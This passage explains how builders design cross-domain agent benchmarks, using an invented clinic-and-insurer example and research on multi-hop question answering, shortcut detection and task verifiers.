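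If V-204 is Ana's only visit, the rule never affects the result. The builder could make the rule matter by adding an appointment she has booked for 27 March. An agent that takes the latest entry in her list of visits would then try to claim for an appointment that has not happened yet. The insurer's code might even accept the claim, because a check that no more than 30 days have passed since the visit would not reject a future date.

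## Writing a storyline and turning it into a user request

After merging the clinic and the insurer, the builder has records, tools and rules but no task. The builder then chooses a sequence of tool calls, finds a reason someone would want all of them, and writes the message that person sends. The reason and the order of events form the storyline. A storyline can make several calls sound like one errand even if none of them depends on another, so the builder must also plan the dependencies.

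### A graph of tool dependencies

In AgentSkiller, Sun and colleagues plan the order of tool calls with a graph for each service. The points are tools, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the second comes after the first. A language model draws the graph from the tool descriptions and the policy, using three kinds of arrow:

| Kind of arrow | Reason for the order | Example |
|---|---|---|
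| State dependency | The later tool works only after the earlier one has changed something | Create a clinical document, then link it to a patient |
| Information flow | The later tool needs a value that the earlier one returns | Search for a customer, then use the customer number to open the profile |
| Storyline flow | People usually do one after the other | View an item, then add it to the cart |

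Information flow creates a hop unless the user has already supplied the value, but a state dependency might not create one. For example, later calls must follow AgentSkiller's login tool, but they use no value from it because it returns only "success" or "failed". The service also stores who has logged in, so in an AgentSkiller version of the clinic, the agent could list Ana's visits without first looking up her patient number. Her request for a receipt would then take one hop instead of two.

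Storyline flow alone never creates a hop. Shoppers usually look at an item before they put it in the cart, but if the customer has already given the product number, the agent can skip the lookup without losing any information it needs. Sun and colleagues describe storyline arrows as a source of realistic variety, but they instruct the model to use one only when the other two kinds would leave a tool unconnected. A storyline arrow may therefore mark a place where the model found no real dependency.

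The graph must have a single starting point, usually the login tool. Every other tool must be reachable from there, and the graph can't contain loops. A program checks these conditions and sends any graph that fails back to the model to redraw.

Another program then lists every path through the graph within a set range of lengths. Each path starts at the login and ends at a tool with no outgoing arrows, or at the maximum length. Suppose the clinic's graph has arrows from the login to "list visits", from "list visits" to "send receipt", and from the login to "book visit". It then has two full paths, one ending with a receipt and the other with a booking.

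For each path, a language model writes a task template with a reason for the errand and placeholders for names and numbers. A second model scores each template from one to five for clarity, coherence, completeness, naturalness and specificity, and the pipeline drops any that score too low. The filter is needed because enumeration also produces sequences that nobody would want.

### Joining a path from each domain

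To make a cross-domain task, a language model takes a path $\tau_A$ from one domain and a path $\tau_B$ from another, and adds a motive $M$:

$$\tau_{\text{cross}} = (\tau_A, \tau_B, M)$$

For Ana's claim, $\tau_A$ would list her clinic visits, $\tau_B$ would read her plan and file the claim, and $M$ would be that she wants her money back.

Before running the joined path, a program looks up whether each half has already worked in its own domain, and discards the pair if either has not. The joined path contains both halves in full, so a call that breaks the insurer's policy on its own will usually break it in the joined task too. If two domains have 50 paths each, and 10 in each domain fail, the program discards 900 of the 2,500 possible pairs without running them.

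Some of these pairs could still work, although Sun and colleagues say they are bound to fail. One cause of failure they mention is a lack of suitable data, and AgentSkiller creates new records for cross-domain tasks. For example, a path that refunds an order might have failed only because the database held no refundable order, and it could work once the pipeline had added one.

The filter also favors halves that can be completed independently. The insurer has no tool that returns the date or price of a clinic visit, so the path that files a claim can pass its single-domain test only if those values come from elsewhere, such as the user. If the joined task keeps this arrangement, Ana will state the price herself, and the agent will not need to look it up at the clinic.

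Adding a motive does not solve this problem, because a motive is much like a storyline arrow between two domains. "I've just moved and I'm getting my health care sorted out" explains why Ana wants both a check-up and a new address on file with her insurer, but the two errands remain independent. To create a cross-domain hop, the builder has to add an information arrow between the two paths, such as requiring the claim to use the price that the clinic's tool returns.

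### Path, objective or outcome first

AgentSkiller starts with a path and writes the request afterward. Every request is therefore based on calls that have already run without errors, and the builder can cover a service's tools systematically. The disadvantage is that the model has to invent a motive for whatever sequence the program gives it. It can usually find one, but the request may still read like a list of calls.

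Yu and colleagues start with an objective that already includes the dependencies between services, then plan and run a reference solution. A model writes the instruction only after that solution succeeds, using the scenario and the results of the run. Planning the dependencies before writing the request makes the task more likely to contain a real dependency.

The model writing the instruction has access to the answers from the reference run, so it can easily leak them into the request. For example, if the run returned a price of $240, the model might include that price in the request. CrossEnv's final filter, which requires two successes in five attempts, would probably not catch this, because a leaked answer makes success more likely.

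Yuan and colleagues use a third order for systems built by others. An agent explores the system without a user request, and a program records what the agent changed or found. If the run fails or leaves too little evidence, the pipeline discards it. Otherwise, a model writes a request for the outcome the agent reached, without describing the steps. The program then restores the starting state, and an agent carries out the request using notes from the exploration.

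If the task changes records, the new run must end in the same state as the exploration, apart from details irrelevant to the task. If the task only looks something up, the evidence from the exploration must support the answer. This method produced 13,824 of the 30,395 examples in Davinci-Tool's training data.

Exploring first ensures that the system can produce the requested outcome, even if the builder does not fully understand its rules. But it limits the tasks to outcomes that the exploring agent reached. In Ana's two services, an agent would discover the claim only if it read about a visit and then took the details to the insurer. The agent also explores without a user's goal, so the model has to add a reason for wanting the result afterward. The second run has notes to follow, so it does not show that the request alone contains enough information. CrossEnv's five trial attempts test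 this better because those agents have only the instruction and the interfaces that any agent would have.

Yuan and colleagues write each cross-domain task in their synthesized environments from the records and rules that the joined domains share, without exploring first. A task can therefore require the agent to carry an identifier from one domain to another.

CrossEnv plans the dependency before writing the request, so its order suits cross-domain hops best of the three. A builder could reduce the risk of leaks by giving the model that writes the instruction the objective and the names of the people involved, but not the values the agent is supposed to find.

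### Storylines across real websites

A builder can also write the storyline before choosing any actions. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, July 2026) does this for agents that browse real websites. The benchmark covers 317 sites. Each request leaves out something the agent must find in the user's browsing history, such as a favorite genre or the page the user visited on a certain date.

The researchers create storylines by giving a language model a list of website categories and asking for errands that use two or three of them. Each errand needs a single goal and a logical order, in which information from one site affects what the user does on the next. The description must explain why the user visits several sites. The prompt also rules out errands that one site could handle, forced connections, and combinations of unrelated tasks, such as "Search for movies AND buy shoes". Finding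 a recipe and then ordering the ingredients would be acceptable.

The model then matches the storylines to invented people by job, hobbies, age and location. One of these people is a 22-year-old student in New York who practices public speaking and meditates. In her storyline, she reads an article about coping with stress on a therapy website, then looks for a guided meditation on another site before giving a speech.

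Yang and colleagues use "hop" to mean a website the agent visits, so a two-hop task involves two sites whether or not any information passes between them. They have 401 two-site storylines and 96 three-site ones. Each storyline leads to two requests, one about a preference and one about a past visit, for a total of 994 requests. Another 1,530 requests involve a single site.

The browsing history comes from recorded visits to the real sites. An agent first explores a site to find a task that someone might repeat, such as looking up a book in a particular genre. The pipeline fixes the person's preferred genre, and the agent repeats the task for five to eight books. The agent must express the preference through a click, a web address or a search, so that the history contains evidence of it. A program adds simulated dates and times. People in the multi-site tasks have about 20 recorded sessions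 each. The agent under test sees material from this history but not the person's profile.

An agent can rarely work out the preferences just by counting clicks. For multi-site requests, a rule that picks the most frequent action in the history finds the right preference only 13% of the time, because the most common clicks are on things like search buttons and cookie banners. A language model that reads the whole history finds it 67% of the time.

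Much of the storyline disappears when a model turns it into a request. The student asks the agent to repeat her browsing session from 21 August, first on the therapy platform and then on the other site, but she doesn't mention the stress or the speech. For requests about preferences, the model gets the actions on each site and a list of words it must not reveal, but not the storyline. In one example from its instructions, the user asks for the specifications of a gadget and then for a recipe in their favorite cuisine. The storyline prompt was supposed to prevent such combinations of unrelated tasks.

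The researchers checked by hand that the order of the sites was logical and suited the person. But an order can be logical even if the step on the second site doesn't depend on anything from the first. In many of these tasks, the agent could find each preference in the history and then visit the sites in either order.

Yang and colleagues tested six models, none of them its developer's strongest, so current agents would probably do better. They also built their own memory system, PACMEM, which stores past visits separately from general preferences. They compared it with others, including ReasoningBank, which mostly stores lessons about how to navigate. The table gives the percentage of requests that one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, completed:

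| What the agent had | Preference, one site | Preference, several sites | Past visit, one site | Past visit, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReasoningBank | 46 | 14 | 40 | 12 |
| PACMEM | 54 | 25 | 65 | 39 |
| The relevant sessions, unprocessed | 85 | 27 | 61 | 16 |

The requests hide the user's preferences, as intended. Without a history, the agent could often reach a suitable kind of page on a single site, but it had no way to know what this user liked.

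The bottom row suggests that finding the right part of the history is not the main difficulty in multi-site tasks about preferences. Given the relevant sessions, the agent completed 85% of the single-site requests but only 27% of the multi-site ones. One likely reason is longer browsing, since the recorded multi-site sessions average 19 steps, compared with 8 for a single site, and the agent has to stop after 30.

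The scoring may also be partly responsible. For requests about preferences, a language model judges whether the agent completed the task from the final page alone, which may not show what the agent did on earlier sites. With PACMEM, the agent reached 84% of the required sites on average and applied the user's preferences in 76% of the multi-site tasks, but it passed the final-page check in only 45%. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can carry a fact from one site to another.

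### Withholding details from the opening message

PersonaTrail hides details in the user's history, and the agent cannot ask about them. In most customer-service tasks, the agent can talk to the user, so the builder can also leave details out of the opening message and let the agent ask for them.

For each task, Sun and colleagues have a language model write three texts from the point of view of a user with a particular problem. One is a complete instruction with all the names and numbers, which serves as a reference. Another gives the user's motive, such as "I have a client meeting in an hour". The third is the opening message, which mentions only the most immediate problem, such as "I'm having trouble with my building access". The agent then has to ask which door the user means or who the visitor is. A simulated user answers from private instructions that contain the missing details.

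Yu and colleagues withhold details only at the hardest of their five training levels. There, the agent starts with a public instruction that leaves out facts about the user. It can use a special tool to ask another language model for them, up to three times per task. Each question uses one of the agent's limited turns but does not count toward the separate limit on actions in the services.

Withholding a detail creates a cross-domain hop only if the agent has to find that detail in another domain. If Ana leaves the price out of her opening message but her private instructions include it, the agent can ask her for it. The task then tests whether the agent asks good questions, but no longer tests whether it can use the clinic's records to fill in the insurer's form. AgentSkiller treats it as an error to ask again for something the user has already provided, but that rule would not stop an agent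 from asking Ana for the price before looking at her visits.

The builder therefore has to decide where the agent should get each fact. If Ana has had several visits, only she can say which one she means, so that belongs in her private instructions. The date and price should come from the clinic, so the builder should leave them out of her opening message and her private instructions. If the agent asks Ana for them, she can say she doesn't remember. This works only if the model playing Ana does not make up an answer.

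The motive can also reveal too much. "I need that $192 before my rent is due" sounds natural, but it includes the amount the insurer should pay. The agent could divide that by the 80% rate in her plan to get the price of the visit without opening the clinic's records.

Ana's opening message could be "My clinic charged me $240 on 3 March. Can you claim it on my insurance? My rent is due next week." It could also be "Can you claim my last clinic visit on my insurance? My rent is due next week." The two sound equally natural, have the same motive, and should lead to the same claim, but only the first gives the agent the date and price. A judge that scores requests for clarity and naturalness could accept either, so the builder needs a separate test for leaked answers.

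## Testing whether a task needs multi-hop reasoning

Ana's two opening messages lead to the same claim, but only one requires the agent to open the clinic's records. A builder with thousands of generated requests needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. Researchers who write reading-comprehension questions faced this problem years earlier, and many of their solutions also work for tools.

### What one service can supply to another

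A task can depend on two services in several ways. Yuan and colleagues mention passing an observation or identifier between domains, doing operations in a required order, and obeying policies that limit changes across domains. Splitting these a little further gives five demands:

| Demand | Example | Does a later call contain the retrieved value? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an identifier | The clinic's file contains Ana's member number, and the insurer finds members only by number | Yes |
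| Use a retrieved value as an argument | The claim needs the price of the visit | Yes |
| Branch on a retrieved fact | The agent may file only if the clinic lists the visit as completed | No |
| Meet a constraint across services | A flight and a hotel must fit one budget | Usually not |
| Follow an order of operations | The agent may pay only after the booking is confirmed | No |

Identifiers and prices can be traced between tools because the same characters appear in one tool's output and another tool's input. Branches and shared budgets can't be traced this way. If the clinic had canceled Ana's visit, a correct agent would not file a claim, and its list of calls would not show why. When a flight and a hotel share a budget, the call that books the hotel does not contain the flight's price. A rule about the order of calls may not require the agent to use any information, since an agent that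 always confirms a booking before paying will obey the rule without reading the booking's status.

The number of tool calls is also a poor guide, because finding the value of one argument can take several hops. *FamilyTool* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Can you call the restaurant my mom likes?" The agent has to find out who the user's mother is, then which restaurant she likes, before it can place the call. The benchmark stores these facts about an invented family in a knowledge graph, a network of people and things joined by labeled links. One model chooses which links to follow, a program looks them up, and a model then writes a single tool call.

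The basic version of FamilyTool has 483 requests about a family of three, and 361 of them need two links. Wang and colleagues added five people, including the grandparents and a teacher, and wrote 455 longer requests. Of these, 387 need three links and three need six. Some requests have two arguments that each need a lookup. For example, a user might want a ticket from the city where their mother lives to her favorite city. In a cross-domain environment, the lookups might be calls to a contacts service and a dining service. But if the agent gets the facts from stored notes about the user, its tool-call log will show one call and no hops.

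### Shortcuts in question answering

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write questions that could be answered only by combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. Their pilot studies showed that it is hard to ask a meaningful question about most sets of paragraphs, just as most pairs of services have no task that would use both. They therefore paired articles where one links to the other. To answer "When was the singer of Radiohead born?", for example, a reader first has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke. The dataset has about 113,000 questions. In its standard setting, a model receives the two necessary paragraphs mixed with eight distractor paragraphs on similar subjects.

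Question-answering researchers count each lookup as a hop. Their two-hop question therefore has two lookups, only one of which depends on the other.

A small difference in wording could make a question answerable from one article instead of two. Yang, Qi and colleagues point out that a reader with only the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" Asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

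Careful instructions to the writers did not remove the problem. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each of the ten paragraphs separately, then gave the answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. The model could not combine information from different paragraphs, yet it scored 67 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The best systems at the time scored about 70.

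In one question, the reader must give the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was established to protect. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

People can take such shortcuts too. On 200 of these linked questions, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs. Min and colleagues also examined 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 required both hops. Another 35 had distractors too weak to hide the answer, 26 contained redundant clues, eight asked for a single fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

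Stronger distractors helped less than expected. When the researchers chose paragraphs that fooled their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it recovered to 60 after they retrained it on similar paragraphs. A change that defeats one version of a model can therefore leave a shortcut that a retrained version can still use.

These experiments showed that a model *could* succeed without connecting facts, but not how often ordinary models did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for this, which they call disconnected reasoning. For a question that needs two facts, they run the model once without the first fact and once without the second. This gives two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with confidence scores $s(a_1)$ and $s(a_2)$. The model could have reached the correct answer $A$ without connecting the facts if

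$$A = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

In other words, the more confident of the two runs' answers is already correct, even though neither run had both facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 72 on HotpotQA, but only about 18 of those points came from combining facts. A much simpler model got roughly as many points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from better use of shortcuts.

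### Building questions that resist shortcuts

The same group then tried to prevent shortcuts while constructing the questions. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) composes long questions from short ones, much as a builder composes a cross-domain task from single-domain steps. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (answer: Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

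The researchers use a simple calculation to explain why the second question must depend on the first. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability $p$, and the steps are independent. It completes all $k$ steps with probability $p^k$. If it can answer the last step alone with probability $r$, however long the chain, the shortcut is more likely to succeed than working through every step whenever $r > p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$, working through every step is more likely to succeed for two steps (0.81) and three (0.73), but less likely for four (0.66). Adding steps to a task with a shortcut at the end therefore gives the shortcut a greater advantage.

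To find such shortcuts, they hide the earlier answer in the later question and give the result to a strong trained model $M$. Let $q_i$ be a short question, $a_i$ its answer and $C$ the paragraphs, and let $q_i^{m_j}$ be the same question with the earlier answer $a_j$ hidden. A composed question is acceptable if

$$M\left(q_i^{m_j}; C\right) \neq a_i \;\text{ for every link } (q_j, q_i), \qquad M\left(q_i; \varnothing\right) \neq a_i \;\text{ for every } q_i$$

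The left-hand part means the model cannot work out who succeeded an unnamed person. If the paragraphs mention only one succession, it probably can, and the filter drops the pair. The right-hand part means the model cannot answer from memory, without the paragraphs. To save effort, the researchers ran the memory check only on the first question in each pair.

The filter kept only 26.5% of the later questions, so most compositions that looked sound had a shortcut. The finished dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. A single-paragraph model scored 65 on HotpotQA but 32 on MuSiQue, and 59 on a version of MuSiQue built without the filter. The score a strong model could reach by disconnected reasoning also fell, from 69 to 38.

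However, the filter's results depend on the model used to run it. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the check with models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the later questions failed it. Researchers still use MuSiQue despite this, including in *ConRAG* (2026) and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026).

MuSiQue also has a stricter version, based on an idea from the 2020 work. Each question appears twice with the same wording, but the paragraphs for the second copy lack a necessary fact. The model has to identify the second copy as unanswerable, and it gets credit only if it judges both copies correctly. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 36 to 2, because a model that doesn't use a fact cannot detect that the fact is missing.

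### From paragraphs to tools

A builder can adapt the disconnected-reasoning test to agents. Two agents get the same request, one with only the clinic's tools and the other with only the insurer's. The builder then combines the clinic's final database from the first run with the insurer's from the second. If the combined databases pass the verifier, the task did not require a cross-domain hop.

Ana's request for a check-up and a change of address fails this test because one agent can book the appointment while the other updates the address. Her claim passes because the insurer's agent has no date or price to enter, and the clinic's agent cannot file the claim.

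Without the insurer, nobody can change Ana's address, so the two-errand request can't be completed. The claim can't be completed either, so removing a service doesn't distinguish these cases. A rule that every service must be necessary therefore needs a second rule about information passing between services. *CAP* has both rules.

Some reading shortcuts are less of a threat with tools. A model that answers questions about text has every paragraph in front of it, so it can answer by picking out the only animal mentioned. An agent receives nothing from the clinic until it calls one of the clinic's tools. Invented records also make memory less useful, because no model should know in advance what an invented clinic charged Ana. This reduces a problem that Trivedi and colleagues warn about in their 2020 test, which can penalize a model for knowing a fact that the researchers removed.

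But agents have shortcuts that readers do not. A simulated user might tell the agent the price if asked, and an insurer's error message might reveal the expected date. Invented identifiers can also be easy to guess. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a user called Maya Chen has the identifier usr-001, which an agent might try without looking it up.

### How often joined tasks pass information between domains

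Yuan and colleagues measured how their cross-domain training examples differ from single-domain ones. One measure is how often an agent moves between domains. If a trajectory has $n$ calls and $D_k$ is the domain of the $k$-th call, the domain-switch ratio is

$$\text{switch ratio} = \frac{\text{number of } k < n \text{ with } D_k \neq D_{k+1}}{n - 1}$$

The researchers measured the share of consecutive pairs of calls that cross from one domain to another. They also looked for entities that a call in one domain produced and a call in another used. To make sure length did not explain the differences, they compared each cross-domain trajectory with single-domain ones that had the same number of calls and a similar amount of text.

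| Measure | Cross-domain examples |
|---|---|
| Consecutive calls that switch domain | 14.50% |
| Cross-domain entity reuse | 5.23% |
| Trajectories with any cross-domain transfer | 6.39% |
| Cross-domain read-to-write (a value read in one domain contributes to a change in another) | 0.98% |

The single-domain examples necessarily score zero on every measure. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the cross-domain data adds coordination as well as length, but the figures support this for only a small share of the data. About one in 16 trajectories contains a detected transfer, and even fewer follow the pattern of Ana's claim, in which the agent reads a value in one domain and writes it in another.

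Even the switch ratio, at 14.5%, is lower than one would expect. A trajectory that uses two domains has to switch at least once. The cross-domain examples average seven calls, or six consecutive pairs, so one switch per trajectory would produce a ratio of about 17%. If the matched trajectories have a similar average length, some of them must use only one domain.

The transfer figures are probably too low, however, because programs that match values can miss a reworded transfer. In the note-to-reminder task, the note says to compare service quotes and ask a company called BioScope about January slots. The agent changes the reminder to "Call BioScope about January cryo-EM slots". The new message clearly depends on the note, but neither text contains the other in full. Matching single words would catch this case, but it would also count many coincidental matches as transfers.

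Matching also misses calculations and branches. If a form required the amount Ana expected to receive, the agent would enter $192, a number that appears in neither database. If the agent declined to file because the clinic had canceled the visit, there would be no later call to match.

The true share of dependent tasks is therefore uncertain, but for half of the trajectories to contain a transfer, the program must have missed about seven of every eight trajectories that had one. Whatever the share, joining domains and asking a model for a coordinated task does not ensure that one domain's results matter in the other, so the builder has to test each task.

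The switch ratio cannot show whether a task needs multi-hop reasoning, because it depends on the order of the calls. If the agent handles Ana's check-up and address by finding the patient, booking the visit, finding the member and changing the address, it switches domains in one of three consecutive pairs of calls, for a ratio of 33%. If it finds the patient and the member first, then books the visit and changes the address, it switches in all three pairs, and the ratio rises to 100%. The calls are the same in both cases, and neither errand depends on the other.

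### A test procedure

A builder can combine these ideas into four checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort. They require only the reference trajectory, a resettable environment and a few extra runs, not a new benchmark.

The first step is to search the request for leaked values. A program lists every value that the reference trajectory takes from one service and uses in another, then looks for each one in the opening message and the simulated user's private instructions. It should recognize the same value in different formats, such as "3 March" and "03/03", and values that simple arithmetic would reveal, as with Ana's mention of $192. When Yuan and colleagues count how often agents on another benchmark reuse earlier outputs, they similarly exclude values already in the request, outputs that repeat an input, and trivial constants.

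The next check is to delete one service's calls from the reference trajectory, such as the clinic's, and see whether every argument in the insurer's calls still has a source, either in the request or in another of the insurer's outputs. If so, the clinic supplies no necessary argument. The same check is repeated for each service. It can miss a branch, because a fact may determine whether to make a call without appearing in the call's arguments.

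The third check, which also covers branches, is to change a value in the earlier service, work out the correct result again, and see whether it differs. If the clinic's price rises from $240 to $310, the correct claim should rise too. If the visit moves from 3 March to 10 February, it falls outside the 30-day limit, and the correct result is no claim. For a shared budget, the builder could raise the price of the flight until the original hotel no longer fits. For an order rule, the builder could instead swap the two calls and see whether the tool or the verifier rejects the new sequence.

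The builder has to choose the new value carefully, because a flight that costs $5 more may leave the best hotel unchanged even though the price matters. The verifier must also use the new correct result, because a stored answer of $240 would fail an agent that correctly claimed $310.

Finally, the builder can give an agent the full request but tools from only one domain, and let it talk to the simulated user. This can reveal shortcuts the builder did not anticipate, including guesses, helpful error messages and a simulated user who makes up a price. For tasks with several changes, the builder can combine the final databases from the separate runs, as in the test for disconnected reasoning.

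A single failed run without the clinic is weak evidence that the task needs it, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time without it will still fail one attempt 70% of the time. That agent will fail five in a row only 17% of the time. The builder should also confirm that an agent with both services can pass, because the restricted agent would also fail a broken task. CrossEnv's requirement of two successes in five attempts shows that a task can be passed, but not that it needs both services.

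### The procedure on Ana's two requests

In one version, Ana writes, "My clinic charged me $240 on 3 March. Can you claim it on my insurance?" In the other, she writes, "Can you claim my last clinic visit on my insurance?" Suppose a bridge rule in the policy lets an agent file a claim only for a visit the clinic lists as completed.

| Check | Request with the date and price | Request without them |
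|---|---|---|
| Search for leaked values | Finds both | Finds neither |
| Remove the clinic's calls | Every argument still has a source | The date and price have no source |
| Raise the clinic's price to $310 | The request still gives $240 | The correct claim becomes $310 |
| Mark the visit as canceled | The correct result becomes no claim | The correct result becomes no claim |
| Try an agent with only the insurer's tools | Files the expected claim | Cannot file it without guessing |

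Without the bridge rule, the first request would effectively be a single-domain task. The agent could find the member, read the plan and file the claim without calling the clinic, for a switch ratio of zero. The rule makes the task depend partly on the clinic, because a careful agent has to look up the visit's status there. That agent makes five calls, and one of the four consecutive pairs switches from the clinic to the insurer, so the ratio is 25%.

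The second request has the same reference trajectory and ratio (25%) as the first, but it requires the agent to carry over the date and price, while the first requires only a yes-or-no check. The task with two unrelated errands had a ratio of at least 33%, so ranking the tasks by how much the agent switches would put that task first, even though neither errand depends on the other.

The last row shows another flaw in the first request. An agent with only the insurer's tools breaks the bridge rule but still files the expected claim, because the visit happens to be completed. A verifier that checks only the final databases would pass it. The builder can fix this by adding a twin task, as in the stricter version of MuSiQue. The twin has the same request, but the clinic has canceled the visit. An agent that never checks the clinic will file a claim in both cases and fail the twin.

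Raising the price makes Ana's message in the first request contradict the clinic's records. A careful agent would ask her about the discrepancy, and the policy doesn't specify which figure to use. It is cleaner to use the second request and leave the date and price out of her private instructions too.

### Screening tasks automatically

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into task generation. The benchmark tests whether agents can find information using both specialized tools and ordinary web search. It has 77 tools and 621 tasks about medicine, finance, maps, videos and the web, and 103 of the tasks combine several domains.

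One multi-domain task asks for the stock symbol of a company that meets four conditions. Its headquarters are in an American city known for its many universities, its loss per share early in the year was slightly under a dollar, its share price more than doubled over part of 2025, and it develops treatments that edit DNA. To write such tasks, one model plans what information to collect, and another calls the specialized tools and returns the facts.

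The first draft of a question often has a shortcut. One condition might identify the company by itself, or a web search might find the answer directly. A model called the refiner therefore splits the question into its conditions and gives each one to a verifier that can only search the web. If a condition reveals too much, the refiner makes it vaguer, for example by replacing a city's name with a description, or combines it with another condition. The process repeats until the verifier can't solve the whole question and no single condition determines the answer.

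This screening makes the tasks harder. In an experiment, accuracy was 45.1% on unscreened tasks and 31.3% on screened ones. The process was less effective when the refiner rewrote conditions without searching the web.

Many shortcuts still remain. In the main evaluation, GPT-5 solved 43 of the 103 multi-domain tasks (41.75%) with only web search and 41 (39.81%) with all the tools. The screening, which also used GPT-5, was supposed to exclude tasks that web search could solve. Some of these tasks may have remained because GPT-5 failed them during screening but solved them on a later attempt. Newer models, with better search skills, would probably solve more of the tasks with web search alone.

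The stopping rule also allows tasks with no hops. An agent could make one list of companies that edit DNA and another of companies whose shares doubled, then find the name on both. The agent needs both conditions, but it can run either search without the other's result. Yang, Qi and colleagues had already separated such questions in HotpotQA from chains in which one answer leads to the next.

A builder who wants cross-domain hops can keep the refinement loop but change its test. The verifier should have full access to one service at a time, rather than web search alone, and should make several attempts. A task would pass only if no combination of these single-service runs completes it, and if changing a fact in one service changes the correct action in another.

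## Verifying tasks and scoring agents

A task that requires both services needs a verifier, the code that checks whether an agent completed it. A verifier can pass an agent that did the wrong thing or fail one that found a correct solution the builder had not thought of. A stricter verifier usually makes fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second.

Builders have five main options. They can compare the final databases with the correct ones, compare only the changes, test separate conditions, run the agent's calls again, or ask a language model to apply a list of criteria. Many benchmarks combine several of these.

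### Comparing databases and changes

Because *τ-bench* compares whole databases, any unwanted booking or edit makes the agent fail. But this works only if there is a single correct result, and it can fail an agent over details that don't matter. For example, if an insurer's system gives each new claim a random number, two correct agents will leave different databases.

Sun and colleagues therefore compare changes. Let $\Delta_{\text{gold}}$ be the changes that the reference trajectory makes to the starting database, and $\Delta_{\text{agent}}$ the changes the agent makes. The agent passes this check if

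$$\Delta_{\text{gold}} \subseteq \Delta_{\text{agent}}$$

The agent's changes must include all the reference changes. The program compares the contents of records and ignores their identifiers, so a random claim number does not cause a mismatch.

The rule has a gap, because it sets no upper limit on what the agent may change. Suppose an agent files Ana's claim correctly and also changes her address. The required claim is there, so the agent passes. Sun and colleagues intend to tolerate extra actions only if they do no damage, but this rule cannot detect damage. Another check has to forbid unwanted changes. For example, the builder could list the harmless extras, such as new entries in an access log, and require

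$$\Delta_{\text{gold}} \subseteq \Delta_{\text{agent}} \subseteq \Delta_{\text{gold}} \cup \Delta_{\text{harmless}}$$

AgentSkiller has two other checks. One compares the agent's tool calls with those in the reference trajectory, but allows extra calls, a different order for independent calls, and small differences in numbers or capitalization. The other uses a language model to look for faults that don't appear in the databases, such as inventing a policy or changing a record without asking the user to confirm. Sun and colleagues counted 9,120 faults in the runs they rejected, and skipped confirmations were the most common, at 30.5%.

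Each check $i$ gives a score $s_i$ of 1 or 0, and the final score is their product:

$$S = \prod_i s_i$$

A single failure therefore makes the whole score 0. This suits errands like Ana's, since a claim for the wrong amount is not much use to her. However, it compounds errors in the checks. If each of three checks wrongly fails 5% of correct runs, and these errors are independent, about 14% of correct runs will fail.

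Comparing tool calls would be too strict if the reference trajectory contained unnecessary lookups, so a program removes any read whose information an earlier call already supplied. It never removes a call that changes a record. In Sun and colleagues' example, the reference lists all accounts with their balances, then checks one user's balance. The second call adds no information, so the agent doesn't have to make it. But an agent that checks only that balance may also have all the information it needs, and it would fail under this rule for not listing the accounts.

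### Testing separate conditions

Yu and colleagues verify tasks with separate rules, often called predicates, some of which check that the services' records agree. Predicates suit tasks with several correct results. For example, if a traveler needs a restaurant near the hotel and a table after the flight lands, the verifier can check the distance and the time without requiring the agent to choose the same restaurant as the reference trajectory.

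Predicates test only what the builder thought of. A verifier that checks for the right claim will miss a changed address unless another predicate forbids that change. Yu and colleagues train agents by giving partial credit for progress and subtracting points for breaking invariants, which are conditions that must remain true. In a benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that breaks an invariant should fail the task.

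CrossEnv tests each verifier and its task in three steps:

1. **Negative cases.** The builder tries results with an operation missing or a value wrong, and the verifier must reject them.
2. **Reference replay.** A program resets the environments and runs the reference trajectory again. It must produce the same results and satisfy every predicate.
3. **Agent attempts.** At least two of an agent's five attempts must pass.

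The negative cases test whether the verifier is too lenient, and the replay tests whether the environment behaves consistently. The agent attempts can show that the instruction lacks a necessary detail or that the verifier accepts only the reference solution.

Yu and colleagues later sampled 100 of the finished tasks, and every reference trajectory still passed. On some of these tasks, they also confirmed that leaving out a required operation prevented a full score and that changing the order of lookups did not. None of these tests involved an agent that did everything required but also did something harmful.

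The agent attempts also determine how hard the surviving tasks are. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that the task survives is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no successes and of exactly one.

| Agent's success rate on the task | Chance that the task survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
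| 10% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 81.25% |
| 90% | 99.95% |

The filter therefore removes most of the hard tasks along with the broken ones. Suppose a builder starts with equal numbers of tasks that the agent solves 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. After the filter, the hardest group shrinks from a third of the tasks to about 4%, and the agent's average success rate rises from 50% to 69%. The filtered set is better suited to training than to comparing the best agents. A lenient verifier or a leaked answer also raises the success rate, so a task with either flaw is more likely to pass the filter.

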